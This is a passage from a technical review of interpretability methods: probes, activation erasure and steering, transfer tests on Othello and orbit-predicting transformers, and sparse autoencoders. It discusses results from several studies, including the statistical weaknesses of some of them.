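After the edit, the probe gives the same output for every input. The researcher then passes the edited activation $h'$ to the rest of the network and checks whether the model performs worse.

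Removing one probe's direction often leaves some information about the attribute behind. Suppose a ball's colour $c$ and the lamp's brightness $n$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. One activation stores $c + n$ and another stores $n$. A probe that subtracts the second from the first recovers the colour perfectly. Removing its direction leaves only the sum of the two activations, $c + 2n$, from which a new probe can still guess the colour correctly in three quarters of cases. The researcher therefore trains a probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until new probes do no better than always giving the most common answer. In this example, the second removal also destroys the brightness information, so a drop in performance would not show which attribute the model needed.

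To shift an attribute, she adds a multiple of the direction instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha w.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the shift.

Both procedures can give misleading results. After an erasure, later layers may recompute the attribute from other information, so performance may not drop even if the model normally uses the erased attribute. A large shift can produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and the outputs may change for that reason alone.

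### Attributes that BERT encodes but does not need

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased six linguistic properties from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. For each property, they removed a set of directions from the activations BERT uses to predict each word, then measured how often its top prediction was still correct. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any edit, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent.

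| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common answer (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
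| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases begin and end, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much erasure reduced BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is not evidence that a model uses the information the probe detects.

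The random-removal control matters most for grammatical role. Erasing grammatical role lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random dimensions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations did nearly as much damage. The evidence that the model uses the broad part of speech is much stronger, because erasing it lowered accuracy by 28 points more than random removal did. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its output layer. This fully restored accuracy for the broad part of speech but not for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had probably removed other information as well.

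The result for phrases also depends on the task. In these tests the input included the word BERT had to predict, so BERT mostly had to copy it. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7 per cent before anything was erased. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9 per cent, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2 per cent. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers might use these boundaries, and an edit near the output would not detect that use.

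### Shifting the ball and paddle in Breakout

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied two models that simulate Atari games so that an agent can practise in the simulation. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise. In Breakout, where a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, linear probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both models. The best $R^2$ for the ball's horizontal position was 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and for its vertical position it was 0.58 and 0.57 respectively. In Pong, the $R^2$ for the ball was at least 0.95 in both models.

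A linear probe on the raw pixels of Breakout could also read the paddle and the score, but not the ball. So by the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, only the ball's position is evidence of a learned world model. In IRIS, the part that turns frames into tokens already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, so most of that learning took place before the transformer.

Zhang then shifted the activations in a middle layer of IRIS along the probes' directions for the ball and the paddle, and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence rose with the size of the shift, with a correlation of 0.97 for each attribute. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations.

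But a correlation this high is weak evidence, because almost any direction would produce it. For a small shift $\alpha$, the divergence grows roughly as $k\alpha^2$, where $k$ depends on the direction. If the shifts are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $k\alpha^2$ is 0.98 for every positive $k$. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions, which could have shown whether $k$ is unusually large for the ball. The divergence also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

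At the largest shift, moving the represented paddle changed the predictions about 16 times as much as moving the represented ball, and Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle. However, equal steps in the activations need not represent equal distances on the screen. A fairer comparison would move the represented ball and paddle by the same number of pixels.

### Where video encoders represent motion

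In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for physical quantities in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two families of video encoders. They made videos of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at various speeds, and trained probes on every layer. They could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. Information about direction was scattered over many patches of the picture before that point, but afterwards a single patch was often enough to read it.

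At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or turn into another shape. In V-JEPA 2, their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent. The activation subspaces that encode direction of motion and possibility overlapped no more than random ones would, so the shared depth does not show that the network uses direction of motion to judge whether a video is possible.

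Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention between nearby patches in the layers around this depth. The table shows how well probes then decoded the direction of motion, distinguished possible from impossible videos, and classified ordinary photographs.

| Attention blocked | Direction, $R^2$ | Possible or impossible (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 7 patches apart in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
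| Up to 3 steps apart in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 step apart | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Blocking local attention damaged both abilities but had little effect on photographs, so Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility depend on the same kind of processing. The last two rows also suggest that neither depends on the other, since direction was still readable in one when plausibility judgements fell almost to chance, and plausibility judgements stayed well above chance in the other when direction nearly disappeared.

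Changing the direction of motion that the network represented took many simultaneous edits. Joseph and colleagues trained a series of probes, removing the activation directions that each had found before training the next. They then edited the activations to make the ball in every film appear to move at 90 degrees, and checked the result with a separate probe trained on different films. Before the edit, this probe's readings were on average 82.9 degrees from the target. Edits based on one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, while edits based on 20 probes reduced it to 11.9. A researcher who edited only one activation direction might have wrongly concluded that the network did not use the ball's direction of motion.

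These edits changed a probe's output, but that does not show that the network uses direction in its predictions. To test whether it does, researchers could run the edited activations through the rest of V-JEPA 2 and check whether its predictor puts the ball on the new path.

### A map that demonstrations make more useful

The same trained model can use an attribute more in one context than in another. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) assigned a fruit to each point of a grid and gave language models a list of fruits produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. The models were not shown the grid, but a model can infer its layout from which fruits follow each other in the list. The researchers then showed the model pairs of fruits two steps apart in one direction, such as "lime" and "fig",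 and asked it to complete another pair.

Models did poorly when given only this problem, but their accuracy improved when the prompt also contained solved problems, each with the fruits in different places. To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues trained probes to recover which fruits were neighbours in the final problem. The probes worked about equally well with and without the solved problems, so the models had formed a map of the grid either way.

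The team then erased the map by replacing each fruit's position along the map's directions with the average over all fruits in every layer. They repeated the search for such directions 20 times. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions and changed the activations by the same amount. Erasing the map reduced the probability of the correct answer more than the random edits did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues describe this larger difference as greater, though still partial, use of the map.

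The demonstrations also changed where the models stored the map. A probe trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations failed on activations from prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the new location makes the map easier for later layers to read, but they acknowledge that demonstrations help in other ways, such as by letting a model rule out some answers. Whether a model uses an attribute can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on training.

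### Representations available for report

A study from the AI company Anthropic looked for the representations that a language model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a small change in the activations. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector in layer $\ell$ at word $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the one in the final layer at the same or a later word, they compute

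$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaged over positions in a thousand texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output weights gives one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

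In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then swapped the chosen concept for another by editing only one of the two parts. With edits of equal size, swaps inside the J-space brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swaps outside it. The J-space is thus privileged in how the model uses it, even though the part inside it accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the representation.

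Some of this difference follows from the definition, because Gurnee and colleagues chose the vectors for their effect on the words a model produces, but their other results are more informative. When they told the model to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space. They also report that a model with its J-space suppressed can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the difference between planning a shopping trip, which people can describe, and adjusting their posture, which they mostly do without noticing.

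An attribute can influence the model without entering the J-space. In one test, the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense. It chose a suitable word, so it must have used the tense, but "past" did not appear in the J-space. When the model was instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while it read the same passage. The J-space is therefore privileged for reporting and some kinds of reasoning, but not for every use of an attribute, and its contents depend on the task. The method can also miss concepts that do not correspond to a single token, so the developer's choice of vocabulary limits what researchers can find.

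### How a flexible mapping can confirm almost any claim

These edits rely on some assumption about how the network encodes attributes, usually that each corresponds to one or more directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what can happen without such a restriction. They study a common test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. A mapping $\phi$ rewrites the activations as two parts, $v$ for one of the algorithm's variables and $r$ for everything else. The researcher takes $v$ from one input and $r$ from another, and converts the combination back into activations:

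$$h' = \phi^{-1}(v_{\text{source}},\, r_{\text{base}}).$$

A swap succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. Researchers usually train $\phi$ to maximize the number of successful swaps.

Too much freedom in choosing the mapping can make this test useless. Suppose there are only two films of the rolling balls, one of a fast red ball that travels far and one of a slow blue ball that stops nearby. A mapping could rewrite the activations for the first film as $(1, 1)$ and those for the second as $(2, 2)$, with the first entry standing for colour. Putting the red ball's colour into the blue ball's film gives $(1, 2)$, which neither film produces. A researcher who believes the network follows colour can choose $\phi^{-1}$ to turn this pair into activations that lead to the answer "far", while one who believes it follows speed can choose activations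 that lead to "near". Both hypotheses then pass the test perfectly, regardless of what the network does.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a mapping exists for any algorithm and any network under five conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are, and no two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. Every possible output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must be large enough to match the algorithm's structure. The network must already solve the task.

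Their experiments went beyond this last condition. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, networks with random weights passed every swap test, although they could not do the task. In a simpler task, which was to judge whether pairs of vectors were equal, the score for an untrained network was above 80 per cent. The score for one proposed algorithm for that task stayed near 50 per cent even with flexible mappings, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a mapping, even when one exists.

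### Whether any restriction can be justified

The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings. On the sentence task, linear mappings scored higher as training progressed, roughly in line with the network's accuracy, whereas the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to favour linear mappings, but that they cannot formally justify the preference. The linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, so it may also have learned part of the task.

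A network's architecture gives some support for linearity. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can immediately use an attribute stored as a direction. At the last step before the output, the network can do little more than take weighted sums. The argument is weaker earlier in the network, because several layers together can extract an attribute that no weighted sum could.

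Researchers can also require a mapping to work on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names. This requirement does not assume that encoding is linear, but researchers still have to decide which differences between inputs a good mapping should ignore.

Researchers can also avoid training the mapping on the result it is supposed to test. The Othello probes were trained only to read the board, not to produce particular moves after an edit, so the effect of the edits on the moves was a real test.

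These safeguards can support a claim that a model uses an attribute without settling how it encodes every attribute, but they are less useful for showing that a model does not use one. If erasing a direction for speed changes a model's predictions and erasing one for stiffness does not, the model may ignore stiffness, or it may encode stiffness in a form that linear edits cannot reach. A researcher who ranks the two by use has to assume that the method detects both equally well.

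## Transfer tests: which attributes guide a model on new tasks

Transfer tests show which attributes have priority when a model learns a new task from a few examples, whereas interventions show which ones it uses on the task it already performs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed such a test, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it uses only the model's answers and not its activations, so it assumes nothing about how the network encodes an attribute.

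### The inductive bias probe

The researcher first chooses a state to test for, such as the Othello board produced by a list of moves. She then creates a task by randomly labelling each state 0 or 1, so that inputs with the same state share a label. She fine-tunes the model on a small sample of labelled inputs and records its predictions for other inputs. Then she returns to the original model and repeats the process with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues did this 100 times for each model, with 100 examples each time.

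The labels are random, so a task has no correct answer for states that the sample leaves out. The test therefore compares the predictions for pairs of inputs. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state of input $x$ and $\hat{m}(x)$ the fine-tuned model's prediction. The two scores are

$$R = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad D = P\big(\hat{m}(x) \ne \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big),$$

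averaged over tasks and pairs of inputs. $R$ measures how far the model respects state, by treating inputs in the same state alike. $D$ measures how far it distinguishes states.

Suppose the games $a_1$ and $a_2$ lead to board A, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ lead to board B. There are four ways to label the two boards. One model labels each game by the board it leads to. Another labels each game by its last move, which is the same in $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, so it treats $a_2$ as if it led to board B.

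| Label of A | Label of B | Follows the board: $a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2$ | Follows the last move: $a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

For the model that follows the board, games with the same board always get the same prediction, so $R = 1$. Games with different boards get different predictions in two of the four tasks, so $D = 0.5$, the best possible value if the model also respects state. For the other model, $a_1$ and $a_2$ get the same prediction in two tasks, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ do in all four, so $R = 6/8 = 0.75$. Only the prediction for $a_1$ differs from those for the games that lead to B, and it does so in two tasks, so $D = 4/16 = 0.25$.

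Both scores are necessary. A model that always answers 0 has a perfect $R$ but a $D$ of 0, while one that guesses at random gets 0.5 on both. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. In this example, the rescaled scores would be $2R - 1$ and $2D$, which give 0.5 on both for the model that follows the last move, and 0 and 1 for random guessing.

### A transformer trained on orbits

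Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force that depends on mass and distance, and physicists can also use his force law to answer questions unrelated to orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the positions of the planets and the sun into tokens, with 7,000 possible values for each coordinate. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position.

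The transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would also score well, but the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from doing that.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. These are continuous, so the team replaced the random labels with random linear functions of the state. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that extrapolates from the true state. The transformer's predictions were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones.

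They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet of our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and the arrows it produced were poor. Then they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. The true law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including

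$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

For an oracle that predicted the force from the most similar true states, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

The experiment shows that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but the experiment does not show that the model contains five other laws. A single fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and the samples were random draws from the same test data. A search for a formula that fits bad predictions could easily find a different one by chance in each draw.

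The experiments allowed for the transformer's inability to infer a planet's mass from its orbit. The sun's pull gives a planet an acceleration of $Gm_{\text{sun}}/r^2$ whatever the planet's mass, and the simulation left out the pull between planets, so a model that predicts only positions has no way to infer planetary mass and no reason to represent it. The force arrows were therefore scaled so that the largest on each planet had length 1, which removes the mass. In the test of force strength, the fine-tuning data included two true values from every test system. In another version, both bodies had similar masses, so their motion did depend on both, but the formula there, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, was also wrong.

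### Lattices and Othello

The simplest test used a lattice, a row of up to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog jumping between lily pads. The model reads a list of the frog's moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the lily pad the frog is on. For Othello, the state is the board.

Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with four architectures that carry a running summary from one token to the next. They also fine-tuned untrained versions of each. The table gives $R$ and $D$, rescaled so that 1 is perfect.

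| Architecture | Lattice, untrained | Lattice, trained | Othello, untrained | Othello, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.57, 0.80 | 0.23, 0.99 | 0.63, 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27, 0.74 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.71, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.87 | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.47, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.69 |

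On the five-position lattice, training raised $R$ for every architecture. On Othello, training did not improve the transformer's $R$, and its $D$ fell from 0.84 to 0.62, even though the trained model's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time.

Linear probes can read the board from an Othello transformer's activations, but the model may not favor the board over other information when it learns a new task. The activations may also record the order of the moves, and fine-tuning can use that order instead.

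The score for distinguishing states, $D$, is harder to interpret. Each board gets a random label, so the labels of two boards that differ in one disc are as unrelated as those of two boards that differ in thirty. A model that gives similar boards similar answers will get a low $D$, although giving such answers is a sensible way to extrapolate on most real tasks.

The results were better on less arbitrary tasks. The team trained the same networks to report which colour had more discs on the board, which half of the board held more black discs, and whether Black had more discs along the edges. Training on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent on the first task, from 85.5 to 96.5 on the second and from 96.7 to 99.6 on the third. The transformer had therefore learned something about the board that carried over to these tasks, even though its scores on the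 random tasks had not improved.

Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores do better on these three tasks, citing correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with the ratio $R/(1-D)$. They give the correlations without signs, and the published scores imply that a higher ratio went with worse performance. For accuracy on the edge task, the correlation across all ten networks is $-0.96$. Much of that correlation is due to the untrained RNN, which has by far the highest ratio (about 23) and the lowest accuracy. $R$ alone correlates positively with accuracy on that task, at about 0.77. The reported correlations are therefore much weaker evidence that the ratio predicts useful transfer than they appear to be.

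### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models might group boards by which moves are legal next, and extrapolate from those groups rather than from the exact board. To test this, they calculated $D$ separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the transformer, $D$ was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. $D$ was also lower for boards with the same legal moves in the other four architectures, and the gap was largest in the RNN (0.52 and 0.80).

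In the lattice, all three moves are legal on every lily pad except the two at the ends. The lattice models were likewise worse at telling the inner pads apart than at telling apart pads with different legal moves. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board. Even when a model got some squares wrong, the legal moves on its predicted board often matched those on the true board.

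This is a state abstraction that keeps the information needed to predict the next token and drops some of the rest. The model only partly merges boards with the same legal moves, since a model that ignored every other difference would have a $D$ of 0 for them. Board similarity could also explain part of the gap, because boards with the same legal moves may have more discs in common. Comparing pairs of boards that differ in the same number of squares would help separate the two explanations.

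If a model kept only one summary of the game, merging boards with the same legal moves would be a mistake, because those boards can have different legal moves two moves later. A transformer can avoid this problem by looking back at the list of moves. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that next-token training alone therefore does not force a transformer to summarise the past at each step. They add a second objective, in which a small network must predict the transformer's next hidden state $h_{t+1}$ from its current state $h_t$ and the next token. If training fully achieves both objectives, $h_t$ must contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future, because the small network can compute each later state in turn from $h_t$ and the tokens that follow, and each state predicts the token after it.

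Predicting further ahead has a similar effect in practice. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) compares transformers that predict different numbers of tokens at once. The more tokens they predicted, the more similar their hidden states became for different paths that led to the same position with the same goal. Similarity increased only slightly for paths that differed in position or goal.

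*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a "myopic" Othello model, whose training does not reward it for storing information that only later predictions need. Probes recovered the board much less well from this model than from a normal one. But the myopic model was also less stable in training and worse at predicting moves, so the missing reward may not be the only reason the board was harder to recover.

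### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit transformer failed because of how its trainers set it up, and they propose three changes.

Their first change concerns the tokens. With 7,000 values per coordinate, each value starts with its own random vector, so neighbouring positions are initially as unrelated as distant ones. In the published orbit model, a linear probe could read a coordinate from these vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. A network that does not know where the planet is cannot work out its distance from the sun. On a simpler data set of sine waves with $V$ possible values and $D$ training tokens, Liu and colleagues found that

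$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, halving the number of values removes 60 per cent of the error, which is slightly more than doubling the data removes. Alternatively, the trainer can give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it does not have to learn the map.

Using ordinary numbers creates another problem. When a model predicts from its own predictions, small errors add up, and the predicted path may take the planet into the sun. Adding random noise to the past positions during training helps, because the model learns to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, the models that used ordinary numbers predicted better than those that used tokens, at every amount of data.

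The third change limits how far back the model can look. If $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $\mathbf{a}$ the acceleration, then for small steps

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\, \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t).$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the rest accounts for gravity. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next. Liu and colleagues trained models that had access to either the last two positions or the last 100, and fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

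| Positions visible | Force, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian. Between these extremes, the force became harder to read and the ellipse became easier to read as the context got longer. The Keplerian model also predicted more accurately, which they attribute to its greater resistance to noise.

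The contrast is one of degree, since both models score about 0.9 even on their weaker set of attributes. The force is also nearly part of the output. By the equation above, it is a weighted sum of the next position and the last two, so a linear probe could read it from any layer that held all three positions. In this data set every sun also has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position.

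This does not refute Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues agree that the original transformer lacked Newton's law, and they examined their own models with probes rather than fine-tuning them on new tasks. Their results support the view that the trainer's choices matter, because changing only the context length changed which attributes were easiest to read. But that change worked because two positions are enough to predict the next one under the equation for gravity. A trainer who wanted only accurate predictions would have chosen the longer context and ended up with a Keplerian model.

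Sometimes more than one law fits the data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of a planet on a circular orbit. It would move in the same way if the pull towards the centre grew with distance, as in a spring, provided the pull was equally strong at that radius. Elongated orbits rule out the spring, because it would put the sun at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus, but they do not rule out a model that uses Kepler's rules, which describe the same orbits as Newton's law. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports one such rule in a model trained on simulated orbits. The frequencies in the model's latent state varied as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, where Kepler's third law requires −1.5.

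### Whether fine-tuning reveals or creates

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to directly testing whether better training improves transfer. They trained transformers of almost the same size as the original on orbits, then fine-tuned all their weights on 25 true forces per orbit. One version predicted the planet's movement relative to its star, and another also predicted how its own hidden state for the planet would change. The table shows how closely the predicted forces matched the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means they were at right angles to the true forces on average.

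| Training before fine-tuning | Direction of the force |
|---|---|
| Next token | 0.34 |
| Next token and true forces | 0.28 |
| Next token, relative positions | 0.37 |
| Next token, relative positions, hidden state | 0.54 |

These are averages over 16 orbits that varied widely, and each version was trained once. Even the best version was far from Newton's law, under which the arrow points at the star.

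Before fine-tuning, Christou and colleagues also tried to read the planet's acceleration from the frozen activations with a linear probe. The probe recovered almost nothing from either version with relative positions (the normalised error was about 0.99 for both). The objective that improved fine-tuning had therefore not made acceleration easier to read beforehand, but it seems to have made the force easier to learn. Earlier training on true forces did not help the model learn them again, though with only one run this could be chance.

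Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model builds on what the model has already learned. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how models keep track of which object is where. The same components did this in the original model and in three fine-tuned versions, which performed better. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) found that fine-tuned models relied on their earlier representations to make decisions, while models trained from scratch on the same task developed other mechanisms. Each study covers a single task, and the evidence in the second is mostly qualitative.

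Fine-tuning an untrained copy shows what the new examples can produce on their own. By this comparison, training on Othello did not raise the transformer's $R$ of 0.70, since the untrained copy scored 0.71. The same starting model can also score differently depending on the amount of fine-tuning, because the scores describe how a model learns from a given amount of data. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of examples from 10 to 500, the trained transformer's $R$ fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its $D$ rose from 0.36 to 0.85. With few examples it gave most boards the same answer, and with many it distinguished even between games that led to the same board.

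### The choice of the postulated state

The researcher also chooses which state to test for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the test's use for finding out what a model represents, because researchers can use it only to accept or reject states that somebody has already thought of.

This test depends less than linear probes do on how the researcher describes the state. Its two scores use only whether inputs have the same state, so they don't change if she describes discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. They do depend on how finely she divides the states. Suppose a model tracks only which moves are legal. With the full board as the state, it would score perfectly on treating identical boards alike but poorly on distinguishing different boards, but it would score perfectly on both measures if she took the set of legal moves as the state.

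For orbits, the choice of tasks again makes the result depend on vocabulary. A planet's position and velocity, together with the mass of its sun, determine its ellipse and its place on that ellipse. A Newtonian and a Keplerian model could therefore group inputs into exactly the same states. But the tasks in the orbit experiment were linear functions of masses, positions and velocities, and the length of an ellipse is not a linear function of these. A model that extrapolated smoothly from the shape of the orbit could fail the test even if it tracked the complete state. Researchers could check for this by repeating the experiment with tasks and an oracle based on Kepler's variables, and seeing whether the transformer comes any closer to that oracle.

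## Feature discovery without labels, and how far it depends on the method

Probes and transfer tests can miss attributes that no one thinks to look for, and a large language or video model may well represent many of them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search the activations without labels. The results of these methods depend on choices such as the size of the search and the random seed.

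### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most popular of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher runs a model on a large body of text or pictures, stores the activations $x$ of one layer, and trains the autoencoder to rebuild them from a few features at a time. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form:

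$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activations into a list $f$ of feature strengths. In the simplest version, called ReLU, the function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, so most features are inactive for any one input. The decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by the strength of its feature and adding the results. Each column is a direction in the space of activations, and together the columns form the dictionary.

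Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second makes it costly to use many features at once. In the ReLU version, $S$ is the sum of the strengths and every column has length 1. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input. After training, the researcher works out what a feature responds to by reading the inputs that activate it most, or asks a language model to do so.

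This loss already favours some attributes. Suppose an attribute occurs in a fraction $p$ of inputs and moves the activations by a distance $a$ along a direction of its own. A feature of strength $f$ for this attribute leaves a loss of $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ each time, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Compared with having no such feature, the average saving is

$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

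An attribute therefore gets a feature by being common and by changing the activations a lot. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the attribute gets no feature, no matter how large the dictionary is or how much the attribute affects the model's outputs. Lampinen and colleagues warned of this bias against less prominent attributes.

### How the penalty merges and splits attributes

Leask and colleagues illustrate another effect of the penalty with colours and shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each as a direction of length 1 at right angles to the other five. The activations for a blue square are the sum of the "blue" and "square" directions. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct these activations exactly.

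| Dictionary | Active for a blue square | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features, one for each colour and shape | Blue, square | 1 and 1 | $2\lambda$ |
| Nine features, one for each combination | Blue square | $\sqrt{2}$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

The dictionary of combinations has a lower training loss, even though the network stores colour and shape separately and the two may be independent. It splits "square" into three features, each combining the shape with a colour, and has no feature for shape alone. Someone who read the features one at a time could conclude that the network has no general representation of a square.

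How far this can go depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. For ten attributes with three values each, a dictionary needs 30 features to represent each value separately, but 59,049 to represent every combination.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

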